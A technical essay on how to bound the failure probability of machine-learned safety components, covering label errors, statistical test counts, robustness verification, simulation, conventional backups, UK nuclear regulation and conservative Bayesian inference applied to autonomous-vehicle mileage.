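When human labels serve as the oracle, a wrong label can make a correct answer look like a failure, or hide a failure if the component gives the same wrong answer.

Testers can correct the false failures by reviewing every disagreement between the component and the labels. This matters a great deal for a reliable component, because label errors can outnumber its real failures. If 1% of 10,000 labels are wrong and the detector fails on 0.1% of the images, about 100 of the roughly 110 disagreements will be label errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found many label errors in image benchmarks made up of pictures that models had got wrong. In one, human reviewers' labels implied that 36% of the original labels were wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that benchmarks derived from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, have error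 rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as ImageNet's own.

Hidden failures are harder to deal with, because reviewers have no particular reason to look at an image on which the component and the label agree. Every failure either shows up as a disagreement or coincides with a wrong label, so:

pfd ≤ disagreement rate + label error rate

The audit of RVL-CDIP found errors in 8.97% of the training labels. If the test labels were equally bad, a component that agreed with all of them would support no claim of an error rate below about 9%. This is a worst case, since the component would have to repeat every labelling mistake. But a network trained on labels from the same people may well learn their systematic mistakes.

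To support a pfd of 10⁻³ this way, a developer could allow 0.05% for each term. For 98% confidence that both terms are within that limit, the developer would need about 9,200 tests without a disagreement and an audit of about 9,200 randomly chosen labels that finds no error. The auditors would also have to be more reliable than the original labellers.

Far fewer extra tests are needed if the oracle misses failures purely at random. An oracle that notices half of all failures, whatever their type, only doubles the number of tests. Real labelling errors seem less random. In KITTI, a collection of driving images, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found missing boxes, misaligned boxes and wrong classes, mostly on small objects. If the labeller and the detector both miss a distant pedestrian, who appears small in the image, the test records no failure.

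Even the label error rate is uncertain. An earlier estimate for RVL-CDIP, from a sample of 1,000 documents per category, was 8.1%. The full review raised it to 8.97%, or 10.45% including documents of mixed type. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* adds that label errors have no single definition, because the count depends on how strictly one judges small or ambiguous objects.

Automated judges could check labels cheaply, but they also make mistakes. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, they missed almost all the errors that a human annotator found in one benchmark. Asking a model repeatedly helps less than it might seem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), seven language models judged 250 items several times each, and repeated judgements of the same item were too strongly correlated to count as independent votes.

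### Allowing for failures in the test

A learned component will often fail during a long test, even with a perfect oracle. If it fails k times in N independent tests, the upper bound on the pfd is the value of q for which k or fewer failures would have probability α:

sum from i = 0 to k of C(N, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)^(N−i) = α

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of N. When k is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier one for a run with no failures. With 10 failures in 10,000 tests, the observed failure rate is 10⁻³ and the 95% upper bound is about 1.7 × 10⁻³.

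| Failures allowed | Tests for a pfd below 10⁻³, 95% confidence | Tests for a pfd below 10⁻³, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | about 6,640 |
| 3 | about 7,750 | about 10,040 |
| 10 | about 16,960 | about 20,140 |

A good component is more likely to pass a longer test that allows some failures than a shorter one that allows none. A detector with a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁴, half the target, has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row, but about a 76% chance of failing no more than 10 times in 17,000. The testers must fix the number of tests and the number of allowed failures beforehand, because a developer who can extend the test after each failure gets extra chances to pass by luck.

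The formula assumes independence, so ten missed frames from one clip are not the same evidence as ten misses on ten different days. Salako and Zhao consider failures in an autonomous-vehicle example where the claim is at most one fatal event in 100 million miles. When the assessor has some belief in positive correlation, isolated failures can eventually allow more confidence than a perfect record, because they rule out perfect correlation. Each failure still adds considerably to the mileage required, and consecutive failures add more. If the assessor believes in positive correlation at least as strongly as in the engineering goal, a few isolated failures leave the guaranteed confidence at zero, however many successes follow.

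Different types of failure may also need separate bounds. A pedestrian detector, for example, would be unlikely to have the same limit for missed people as for needless stops. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a classifier's false positives and false negatives, with a joint prior over their probabilities.

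### What carries over after retraining?

After finding failures, developers usually retrain the component, which can change its answers on demands that the old version handled correctly. The retrained component therefore has its own unknown pfd. IEC 61508 accepts experience from past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict because a small change rarely makes a system far less reliable. Retraining a network may not count as a small change, however.

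Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate what an assessor can conclude from a belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. If an assessor knows that the old pfd is 0.001 and is 90% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version's expected pfd could be as high as 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1, or about 0.101. As with doubt about any claimed pfd, the worst case is that the new version always fails if it is worse. A few clean tests rule out that possibility. In a similar example, where the assessor is 99% sure that the old pfd is at most 0.001, ten clean tests reduce the worst case to 0.0051 and 1,000 reduce it to 0.00104. After 10,000 it is still 0.001, because believing that the new version is no worse gives no reason to believe that it is better. The old record therefore reduces the testing needed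 to support a claim close to the old pfd, but does not help support a stricter one.

Littlewood and colleagues show that it is optimistic to avoid this limit by using the assessor's probability distribution for the old pfd as the prior for the new one, even if the new version is certainly no worse. The middle column below is calculated for comparison with their worst case. In this example, the old system's distribution has a mean of about 0.001.

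| Failure-free tests of the new version | Expected pfd with the old distribution as the prior | Worst-case expected pfd if the new version is certainly no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 0.00047 | 0.00050 |
| 10,000 | 0.000083 | 0.000138 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000089 | 0.0000263 |

The shortcut fails because an improvement can turn a terrible system, which testing would soon have exposed, into a mediocre one that is more likely to pass. A test run without failures is then weaker evidence that the new version is good. The old distribution leaves out this possibility, which makes the expected pfd about three times too low after 100,000 tests.

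How confident an assessor can be in an improvement depends on what changed. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor. The new system should fail only on demands where the old one would also have failed, so its pfd can't be higher unless the monitor causes failures. This argument applies when a monitor is added and the network is left unchanged. Retraining is closer to their example of fixing a known fault, where confidence depends on how often such fixes have made things worse.

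Developers can also run both versions on the same fresh, labelled demands. Suppose the new version corrects seven of the old one's failures and introduces one new failure. An assessor with a uniform prior for the chance that a changed outcome is a correction should then be about 98% confident that the new version is better on that test profile.

A longer clean record for the old version doesn't always increase confidence in the new one. In an example about autonomous vehicles, Salako and colleagues suppose that the assessor is 90% sure that each version meets a strict engineering goal and 95% sure that the new one is no worse than the old. By their formula, a clean record for the old version can raise the guaranteed confidence in the new one to about 94%, at around 460 million miles. Beyond that, the guaranteed confidence starts to fall. The stated beliefs allow for the old version being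 superb and the new one just missing the target, and a longer clean record makes it more likely that the old version is superb. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find this worst case absurd, and they suggest checking whether the assessor has left out relevant evidence.

When the component changes, developers can reuse labelled demands more easily than test results. If they keep a random sample of service images out of training, they can test each new detector on it with little effort, subject to the correction for repeated use. Recorded inputs are less useful for a component that steers the car, because a different steering decision would have led to different images.

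## What can serve as the second leg for a learned component?

When the first leg is a test of a learned component, an assessor may doubt the test profile, the labels and the independence of the tests. A second leg would then have to make up for all three doubts. For protection software, the second leg could be a mathematical proof.

### What the proof did for protection software

A proof that software contains no faults covers every demand, however often each one occurs. If the testers misjudged the mix of pipe leaks and power losses, the bound from testing could be wrong, but the proof would still hold.

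Such a proof needs a formal specification that gives the correct response to every input. Even with that specification, a claim of perfection is hard to believe. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a consensus that nobody can credibly make that claim for software of even modest complexity.

A pedestrian detector has no formal specification, so there is no theorem to prove. A claim that it never misses a pedestrian would usually be false anyway, since even a good detector misses some. Bloomfield and Littlewood think that after engineers repair a fault in conventional software, the flawed proof might still support some confidence when combined with evidence that the repair worked. Retraining a network can change its behaviour on any input, so it is much harder to argue that a repair has removed a particular type of fault.

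Developers can still prove narrower properties. For example, a few lines of conventional code after the network can guarantee that a steering command never exceeds a limit. The guarantee holds for every input, but a car can hit someone while steering within the limit.

### The cost of a weaker second leg

Suppose the second leg leaves a doubt of 0.3 even when its assumptions hold, while α and both assumption doubts remain at 0.1 and the two legs' assumptions are independent. Bloomfield and Littlewood's general formula covers this case, but the figures below are not from their paper. As before, two valid legs together count only as much as the stronger one.

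| Testing assumptions | Second leg's assumptions | Probability | Doubt about the claim | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.081 |
| True | False | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| False | True | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.027 |
| False | False | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 |

The total doubt is 0.127, so the assessor can be 87.3% confident. Testing alone gives 81%, and testing with a proof gives 98.1%. The weak leg alone would give only 63%.

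The second leg improves on testing alone only when the testing assumptions are false and its own are true. In those cases, it reduces the doubt from 1 to 0.3. As before, the gain disappears if both sets of assumptions are always false together.

Extra testing also raises confidence more when the second leg is weak than when it is a proof. Doubling the run from 2,302 tests to 4,603 reduces α to 0.01 and raises confidence from 87.3% to 95.4% with the weak leg, but only from 98.1% to 98.9% with a proof.

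For a learned component, the testing assumption most likely to be false is that the test profile matches deployment. A useful second leg therefore has to remain valid even if the developers have misjudged the demands the component will face in deployment.

### Formal robustness verification

Robustness verification comes closest to the old proof leg. A verifier takes one image and a small distance, usually a limit on how much any pixel may change, and tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image within that distance. A successful proof covers far more images than anyone could test, and it holds regardless of how often they occur.

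A robustness proof shows that a classifier gives the same answer throughout a region around an image, but that answer may be wrong. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to everything, which is perfectly robust but useless. The proof supports a reliability claim only if someone also knows the correct label for the whole region.

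Dong and colleagues tried a verifier called AI2 on four networks, using the region around one image for each, and it could not verify any of them. Two read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and had about 200,000 parameters. The other two sorted small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes and had about 15 million.

An attack program showed that one of the photograph networks was not robust, by finding a change well inside the region that altered the network's answer. For the other three, the smallest such change it found lay outside the region. Those networks may have been robust throughout the region even though AI2 did not prove it, because AI2's approximation can include outputs the network never produces. The test was also demanding, because the regions were nearly as large as the separation between differently labelled images allowed.

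A newer verifier might do better on these networks. However, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, describes current techniques for understanding and verifying machine learning as immature.

A partial proof does little to lower the calculated failure probability. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the calculation on the share of a region that the proof covers. (They equate the failure probability with the covered share, but they must mean the uncovered share.) An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a proof that holds for changes up to 99% of the permitted size in every pixel covers 0.99^784 of the region's volume, or about 0.04%. If the assessor counts the rest as failures, the estimated failure probability is 99.96%.

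A larger problem, even with a perfect verifier, is that a proof about one photograph of a pedestrian in sunshine does not cover a pedestrian in fog, because fog changes most of the pixels by far more than the permitted amount. To claim a pfd below 10⁻³ from such proofs, a developer would have to show that at least 99.9% of deployment demands fall inside regions with a proof and a correct label. The obvious way to show this is to draw several thousand demands from the operational profile and check them. The pfd claim therefore still depends on knowing the right profile, even though the proofs hold under any profile.

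### The reliability model of Dong and colleagues

Dong and colleagues built this dependence on the profile into their model. They estimate the probability that a classifier mislabels a random input, which is its pfd when each input is one demand. They illustrate the method with a network that sorts points in a square into two classes.

1. They divide the inputs into cells small enough for all the points in a cell to have the same correct label. They estimate the necessary size from the distance between known points with different labels. The square gets 250 × 250 cells.
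2. They estimate each cell's share of the operational profile, Opᵢ, by smoothing out the collected data so that places near many data points get a high probability.
3. They estimate the probability λᵢ that the network misclassifies a random input from the cell. Data points in the cell supply the correct label. If the cell is empty, the network's own majority answer counts as correct. If it contains conflicting labels, they set λᵢ to 1.
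4. They combine the cells, along with the uncertainty of the estimates:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

This is the same weighted sum that Bishop and Povyakalo use for classes of demand, with cells in place of plant events. If all the cells count equally, the failure probability in the example is 0.30%. With the estimated profile it is 0.49%, because the network's errors cluster near the boundary between the classes, where demands are also most common. If the estimated shares are wrong, the result is wrong too, however carefully the developers tested each cell.

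Images have far too many cells for this approach. Dividing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph into ten intervals would give 10^3072 cells. Dong and colleagues instead use a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and estimate the profile from those. They then test only the regions around a sample of the images and average the results, weighted by the profile.

The table compares their estimates with ordinary test error. "Adversarial" means that the developers trained the network on images altered to mislead it.

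| Data and training | Test error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a square, main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Points in a square, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Points in a square, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST, normal | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

Dong and colleagues' method assumes that the test data come from the operational profile. If they do, test error directly estimates the failure probability, yet Dong and colleagues consider their own estimate more informative. Worryingly, the two estimates differ by a factor of 50 for the normal MNIST network. For CIFAR-10, even which network is better depends on the estimate used.

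Several features of the method could explain the gaps. In an empty cell, the label comes from the network's own outputs, so a network that is consistently wrong is scored as fully correct. The MNIST estimate used 70,000 regions, the size of the whole dataset including the 60,000 training images, so the inclusion of training images probably improved the result. The high CIFAR-10 figures come from adding random noise to every pixel, which may be much harsher than anything a camera would produce.

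The weighting for images also seems to count common demands twice. Suppose 90 of 100 collected images come from a daytime region and 10 from a night-time region of the same size. Sampling from these images already gives night its correct share of 10%. If each image is also weighted by its region's frequency, night's share falls to (10 × 0.1)/(90 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1), or 1.2%. A network that fails mostly at night would then look much safer than it is.

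The published upper bounds don't help much either. In the main example, the 97.5% bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. Putting the variance from the same table into the paper's formula gives a bound of about 0.88%. The bound for images leaves out uncertainty about the profile, which Dong and colleagues assume is negligible.

Dong and colleagues applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and its docking cage. A fault tree linked misclassification to the vehicle coming too close to the equipment it was inspecting. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability in the simulation, but on a real ground robot that read five types of sign, it reduced the detector's average precision from 0.99 to 0.80. They warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. They also assessed a decision tree that helps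 hospitals treat cancer patients with COVID-19. Their estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples, which supports the sampling method but doesn't show that the assumed inputs match real patients.

Later work has kept parts of this approach. CUBICS uses a similar weighted sum but replaces the cells and random noise with recognisable situations and labelled images. Levy and Perl's proposal still relies on small random changes to inputs.

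The model's main weakness as a second leg is that it fails along with the first leg if the same unrepresentative images supply both the tests and the region weights. Dong and colleagues admit that a dataset may not represent operation, since developers often collect equal numbers of each type of input for training. An operator can reduce this risk by estimating the weights from separate deployment data, which don't need labels. If the profile later changes, the operator can recalculate the sum without repeating the tests, as long as the failure rates within the regions stay the same.

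### Simulation

A simulator can produce demands that are too rare or dangerous to collect, along with the correct label for each. Testing on these demands can support a claim that the component seldom fails in simulation. To extend that claim to real use, an assessor has to assume that the component fails about as often on real demands as on simulated ones.

Testing in simulation assumes that the simulator is faithful, which is a stronger assumption for a camera-based pedestrian detector than for a reactor trip system. A simulator for the trip system has to reproduce a few signals, such as temperature and pressure, while one for the detector has to reproduce whatever image features the network relies on, and nobody has a list of those. Dong and colleagues accept simulation if developers can justify its fidelity, cover enough scenarios and run some real tests to check it.

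Simulation copes well with errors in the profile when developers know the classes of demand but not their shares, because the 47,000 tests calculated earlier for 1,000 classes would be easy to run in a simulator. But it can't help with a type of demand that nobody thought to simulate.

An assessor can allow for imperfect simulation fidelity by assuming a limit on the error. If real demands cause failures at most five times as often as simulated ones, the simulated pfd must be below 2 × 10⁻⁴ to support a real pfd below 10⁻³. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 23,000 failure-free tests instead of 4,603. The assessor still needs evidence from real demands to justify the factor of five, and that evidence may be scarce in the classes of demand for which simulation was attractive.

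Synthetic data can also fill gaps in training. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), an Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) report on trials with two image-analysis applications, gives the example of finding defects in manufactured parts. High manufacturing quality leaves few defects to learn from, so developers may need synthetic images or data from other applications. If they use the same simulator for training and testing, any feature it reproduces incorrectly will affect both the network and its tests.

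### Evidence about the data and the development process

Developers can document how they collected and labelled the data, who checked the labels, how they kept test images out of training and how they control changes. For conventional software, such evidence formed part of the case for Sizewell B. It supports a claim that the developers worked carefully, but this does not imply any particular pfd.

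Much of this evidence is about the assumptions of the testing leg. An audit that finds few label errors gives more reason to trust the oracle, and records of random sampling make independence more plausible. Such evidence therefore fits most naturally in the calculation as a reduction in the testing leg's assumption doubt. Reducing that doubt from 0.1 to 0.05, with α still at 0.1, raises confidence from 81% to 85.5%, which is most of the gain from the weak second leg. But an assessor who uses an audit to reduce the assumption doubt cannot also count the same audit as a separate leg.

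Process evidence is also tied to the use the developers had in mind. If a company moves its detector to another country, the records of data collection are still accurate, but they describe streets in the original country. An earlier trial by the UK regulators led to advice to assume that existing training data are no longer adequate when a system moves to a new operation or phase, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. An operator that buys the component may struggle to get process evidence at all, since ONR warns that intellectual property can become an issue when operators ask suppliers for it.

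### A conventional backup channel

Engineers can also add a conventional system that acts when the learned component doesn't. This supports a claim about the combined system, rather than adding evidence that the learned component is reliable.

Adelard gives the example of a learned trip function with a conventional system or an operator as backup. If either channel can trip the reactor, the combined system fails only when both do:

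pfd of the system = pfd of the backup × probability that the learned component fails when the backup fails

The last factor can't exceed 1, so the system is at least as reliable as its backup. Adelard doesn't give a pfd for the example, but the hard-wired secondary system at Sizewell B was required to have a pfd of 10⁻⁴. With a backup that good, the whole system would have a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴ even if the learned component failed every time.

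A conventional backup is the only candidate that can support a strict claim when the developers have misjudged the demands on the learned component. The backup must respond to all the same demands, and the learned component must not be able to block it. Its probability of failure on demand (pfd) must also hold for the demands of real operation. But because the backup is conventional, engineers can write its specification and give it its own proof leg.

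Claiming more than the backup provides is much harder. If the backup's pfd is 10⁻⁴, a system pfd of 10⁻⁵ requires the learned component to work on at least nine in ten of the demands on which the backup fails. Showing this at 99% confidence takes only 44 failure-free tests, but they must be a representative sample of those demands. Collecting them would take about 440,000 ordinary demands, because the backup fails on only one in 10,000. Multiplying a learned component's pfd of 10⁻³ by the backup's 10⁻⁴ gives a system pfd of 10⁻⁷, but only if the two fail independently. Bloomfield and Littlewood say that such claims of independence are generally not believable.

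The backup does not prevent needless trips. Adelard points out that false alarms from the learned function would shut down the plant, so the function still has to be fairly reliable to be useful.

Developers use a network for pedestrian detection because no conventional system can do the whole job. A radar brake might stop the car for a solid object ahead but miss a child about to step off the pavement. Suppose the brake handles 95% of demands perfectly and can't help with the rest. For a system pfd of 10⁻³, the detector may then fail on at most 2% of the remaining demands, and showing this at 99% confidence takes 228 failure-free tests. The bound on the system pfd depends on the 5% share, and doubles if the share is really 10%.

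Where no conventional backup exists, Adelard suggests that a simpler model, such as a decision tree, could check a deep network's decisions and veto unsafe ones. A decision tree is easier to inspect, but someone still has to show that it recognises unsafe decisions. Adelard also warns that restrictions on a safety-critical learned component could become so tight that it offers no benefit over a conventional one.

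### What regulators and standards ask for

British nuclear regulation also uses two legs for computer-based safety systems. The first, production excellence, concerns how well the supplier specified, built and checked the system. The second, independent confidence-building measures, consists of further examinations and tests of the finished system by people independent of the supplier. The testing leg belongs with these measures, as did the statistical tests proposed for the UK EPR. Production excellence is harder to show for a learned component because its design can't be traced from a complete specification.

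ONR says that research it commissioned in 2021 found its approach to regulating AI "fundamentally sound", with some room for improvement. Adelard, a consultant, has since recommended considering replacing the two existing legs with more detailed arguments built from claims, evidence and the properties a system must have. ONR has not adopted this recommendation as policy in its 2026 report.

That report is not a formal regulatory position either. It covers only single-task learned components trained in advance on labelled data. ONR found no fundamental reason why the two proposed applications would be incompatible with existing regulation. It wants assurance to address whether the system is suitable, whether the data and supporting tools are adequate, and how strong the tests and verification are. For the near term, it expects the set of evidence to be defined separately for each application,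 in proportion to the component's role and the risk.

ONR also warns that a shift in the data can invalidate earlier assurance claims. It recommends assessing the effect of each change to decide how much of the evidence to renew, since not every change requires complete revalidation.

ONR is more cautious about components whose failure would have serious consequences. According to its summary of research it commissioned, nobody has yet found a suitable way to assure the safety and security of such components. The same research found that operators could use AI successfully in many nuclear applications if they combined it with other technologies. This favours the backup channel over the other candidates.

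Standards do not yet provide a second leg. Adelard considers AI standards too immature to be a solid foundation for assessing these systems. ONR refers developers to guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, which covers hazard analysis, specification, architecture, choice of data and verification. That guidance draws heavily on IEC 61508, whose conditions for statistical testing are hard for a learned component to meet.

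Adelard's scheme ranks risks by the consequences of a failure and how easily a conventional monitor could detect it. It leaves out how often failures occur, which a pfd claim requires, because this may be too hard to determine for machine learning, especially on inputs unlike the training data. Adelard expects the first learned components to gain acceptance in low-integrity applications within one to five years, and in critical systems in three to ten years. It judges that the nuclear industry is still in the early stages of identifying the problems.

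## How can evidence from a second leg be combined with test results?

Most candidates for a second leg prove little about a learned component, but they can give an assessor some confidence in it before the tests begin. Bloomfield and Littlewood's formulas treat this confidence as a fixed number alongside the test result. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from this confidence and updates it with the test results.

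A full Bayesian calculation needs a prior over every possible pfd, and no second leg for a learned component can supply one. At best, the leg supports a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴. Many priors fit that belief, and conservative Bayesian inference finds the lowest confidence that any of them would give after the tests. The usual shortcut is to pick a convenient prior, such as the uniform one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) object in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this adds unjustified assumptions, and that these can determine the result when the tests produce few or no failures.

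### Deriving the bound

Suppose the second leg gives confidence θ that the pfd is at most ε, and the claim is that the pfd is at most p, where p is larger than ε. (Here p is the claimed bound, not an assumption doubt.) The belief fixes how much probability lies on each side of ε, but not where on each side. The worst case places it so that n tests without a failure support the claim as little as possible:

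1. The probability θ belongs somewhere between 0 and ε. A system with pfd x passes n tests with probability (1 − x)^n, so a clean run favours good systems least if they are only just good enough. All of θ therefore goes at ε.
2. The remaining 1 − θ belongs above ε. Any of it between ε and p would make the claim true, so the worst case puts all of it above p. The systems there that are most likely to pass have a pfd just above p.

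Bayes' rule then gives:

confidence ≥ θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The same result is easier to use as odds:

odds that the claim is true ≥ θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]^n

If θ is 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1. Confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so the tests have to multiply the odds by 11. With ε at 10⁻⁴ and p at 10⁻³, each passed test multiplies them by about 1.0009, so 2,663 passed tests are enough.

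| Confidence from the second leg that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence in 10⁻³ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7,543 |
| 50% | 5,103 |
| 90% | 2,663 |
| 95% | 1,834 |
| 99% | 0 |

The frequentist calculation requires 4,603 tests and no second leg. The conservative method requires fewer only if θ is above about 61%. Although the two kinds of confidence differ in meaning, an assessor who hopes to run fewer tests needs a fairly convincing second leg.

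A stricter ε barely reduces the number of tests needed. If the second leg supports 90% confidence in 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the number falls only from 2,663 to 2,421, and even 90% confidence in a pfd of exactly zero would reduce it only to 2,397. Raising θ from 90% to 95% reduces it far more. A developer should therefore try to strengthen the case for 10⁻⁴ before trying to argue for 10⁻⁵.

However, ε has to be well below p. For a claim of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the assessor with 90% confidence in 10⁻⁴ needs 23,976 tests, slightly more than the frequentist number. For a claim of exactly 10⁻⁴, the guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however many tests the system passes. For any stricter claim, it is zero, because the belief is consistent with all the good systems having a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁴.

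The bound also depends on the testing leg's assumptions being true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they are false, in which case the assessor ignores the tests and relies on the second leg's 90% confidence. If that 10% stays fixed, as in Bloomfield and Littlewood's formulas, the overall confidence is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 98.1%. This calculation requires 90% confidence in the second leg to be justified even when the testing assumptions are false. The second leg must also use separate evidence, since test results that helped to set θ cannot be counted again among the n tests.

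### When the test profile may be wrong

The formula assumes that the test profile matches the operational profile. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) suggest that Bishop and Povyakalo's treatment of mismatched profiles could be added to the method, but they do not add it. The derivation below is not from either paper.

Suppose that each class's share of deployment demands is between 1/S and S times its share of the tests. By the earlier argument about density ratios, the pfd in deployment is then also between 1/S and S times the pfd on the test profile.

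Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the pfd in deployment is at most ε. A system with a deployment pfd of ε could have a pfd as high as Sε in testing, if its failures fall in classes that the testers oversampled. This makes a clean run less likely for a good system. A system with a deployment pfd just above p could have a pfd as low as p/S in testing, if its failures fall in undersampled classes, which makes a clean run more likely for a bad one. The same mismatch allows both, because nobody knows in which classes the failures lie. The bound becomes:

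confidence ≥ θ(1 − Sε)^n / [θ(1 − Sε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p/S)^n]

More tests increase the guaranteed confidence only if Sε is below p/S, or equivalently if S² is below p/ε. With ε at 10⁻⁴ and p at 10⁻³, S has to be below about 3.2. If S is 4, 5,000 failure-free tests lower the guaranteed confidence from 90% to 81%, because in the worst case the good system fails more often in testing than the bad one.

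The second leg may instead support a belief about the pfd on the test profile, for example when it comes from an analysis of the images in the test collection. Then ε stays the same and p falls to p/S, so testing helps as long as S is below p/ε, which is 10 in this example. The table uses a θ of 0.9 and a target of 99% confidence in 10⁻³.

| S | Frequentist tests | Tests if the belief concerns deployment | Tests if the belief concerns the test profile |
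|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,603 | 2,663 | 2,663 |
| 2 | 9,209 | 7,991 | 5,993 |
| 3 | 13,814 | about 72,000 | 10,275 |
| 4 | 18,419 | no number is enough | 15,984 |

When S is 2, a belief about deployment reduces the number of tests the frequentist approach requires by only 13%, compared with 42% when the profiles match. When S is 3, the assessor would do better to ignore the second leg and use the frequentist bound. A belief about the test profile works better in these cases, but it makes the second leg depend on the same images as the first.

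These are small mismatches for a learned component. S was 4 in the earlier example of people at night, and 112 when fog at dawn or dusk grew to 10% of demands. If the belief is about deployment, tolerating an S of 10 would require the second leg to support an ε below 10⁻⁵, which few people would believe of a pedestrian detector.

### A safety argument for deep networks

Zhao and colleagues' framework applies the method to networks whose parameters stay fixed in operation. Evidence from development provides the partial belief, and a record of operation or field testing then strengthens it. The partial belief can be a confidence in some ε, an upper limit on the expected pfd, a confidence that the pfd is exactly zero, or a confidence that the system would pass a given number of tests. Each combination of belief and claim needs its own theorem, and some don't have one yet.

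For conventional software, an assessor might have some confidence that the program contains no faults at all. Zhao and colleagues look for a counterpart for networks by splitting a network's error into three parts. The first is unavoidable because the right answer is uncertain, as when two people label the same image differently. The second is the gap between the best possible classifier and the best network with the chosen architecture. The third is the gap between that network and the one that training produced. They regard development as an attempt to bring the last two parts to zero, and suggest that an assessor could have some confidence that it has succeeded. Much confidence of this kind seems hard to justify for a detector like the one that missed a third of the people in Herd and colleagues' data.

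In their worked example, ε and θ come from robustness verification. The inputs lie on a line, and a verifier has proved that the network's answer stays the same within a short interval around each of several known points. The pfd is at most ε if the intervals cover all but a fraction ε of the line, demands are spread evenly along it, and the network answers correctly throughout each interval. The doubt 1 − θ covers the chance that the verifier has a bug or that the correct label changes within an interval.

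This method works on a line but not for images, where even a nearly complete proof can leave almost all of a region uncovered, as in the earlier 784-pixel example. That would put ε close to 1. No amount of testing can support a pfd below ε, so the method could not support any useful pfd.

Zhao and colleagues did not apply their framework to a real system. They call quantifying other development activities an open challenge, and expect assessors to need expert judgement and records of how similarly developed networks performed. They also mention a belief that dependence between tests has a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, though they ask for further study. Salako and Zhao's later results contradict that belief.

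### Autonomous vehicles and the RAND study

The vehicle study by Zhao and colleagues has more concrete results. It treats each mile as a demand and a fatal event as the failure, and compares its answers with those of a widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The RAND study used the frequentist calculation. Zhao and colleagues ask five questions:

1. How many miles without a death would support a claim about safety?
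2. How many miles would it take if there had been deaths?
3. How many extra miles would make up for one new death?
4. How many miles would the vehicle need in a new city?
5. How many miles would a new version need?

American human drivers had a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND method requires 275 million miles without a death before an assessor can claim with 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle is at least this safe. The conservative method requires 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and 476 million if that initial confidence is only 10%.

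The saving of about 200 million miles comes entirely from the second leg, so the 90% needs a very good justification. Zhao and colleagues have in mind a vehicle whose learned driving functions are backed by simpler safety systems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. These systems are the backup channel discussed earlier, used here as the basis for a belief about the whole vehicle.

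The required distances are practical for machines with a less demanding reliability target. Zhao and colleagues suggest industrial or agricultural vehicles in restricted areas as examples. Starting from 90% confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per mile, their formula requires about 830 failure-free miles to reach 95% confidence in a rate of 10⁻³, compared with 2,995 under the frequentist formula.

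The calculation is the same for a new city as for a new version. Suppose the vehicle has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, which is enough to support the claim there. If the assessor is certain that city B is no more dangerous for the vehicle, the claim carries over without further driving. At 99% certainty, the vehicle needs another 19 million miles in city B. At 80%, it needs about 177 million by their formula, though they give about 170 million.

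The last figure is more than twice what city A required from the start because the assessor can justify less initial confidence about city B. The assessor began with 90% confidence that the vehicle met the engineering goal in city A. Combined with 80% confidence that city B is no worse, this guarantees only 70% confidence that the vehicle meets the goal in city B. Starting afresh in city B with 70% confidence would take about 194 million miles, so the record from city A saves some driving, though not much.

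### When the tests include failures

Failures greatly increase the mileage that the conservative method requires. Zhao and colleagues consider a claim that a system is 20% better than human drivers, and suppose that 43 deaths have occurred. Supporting the claim then requires about 5 billion miles under the RAND method, 6.4 billion with a uniform prior, and about 79 billion under the conservative method with θ at 90%.

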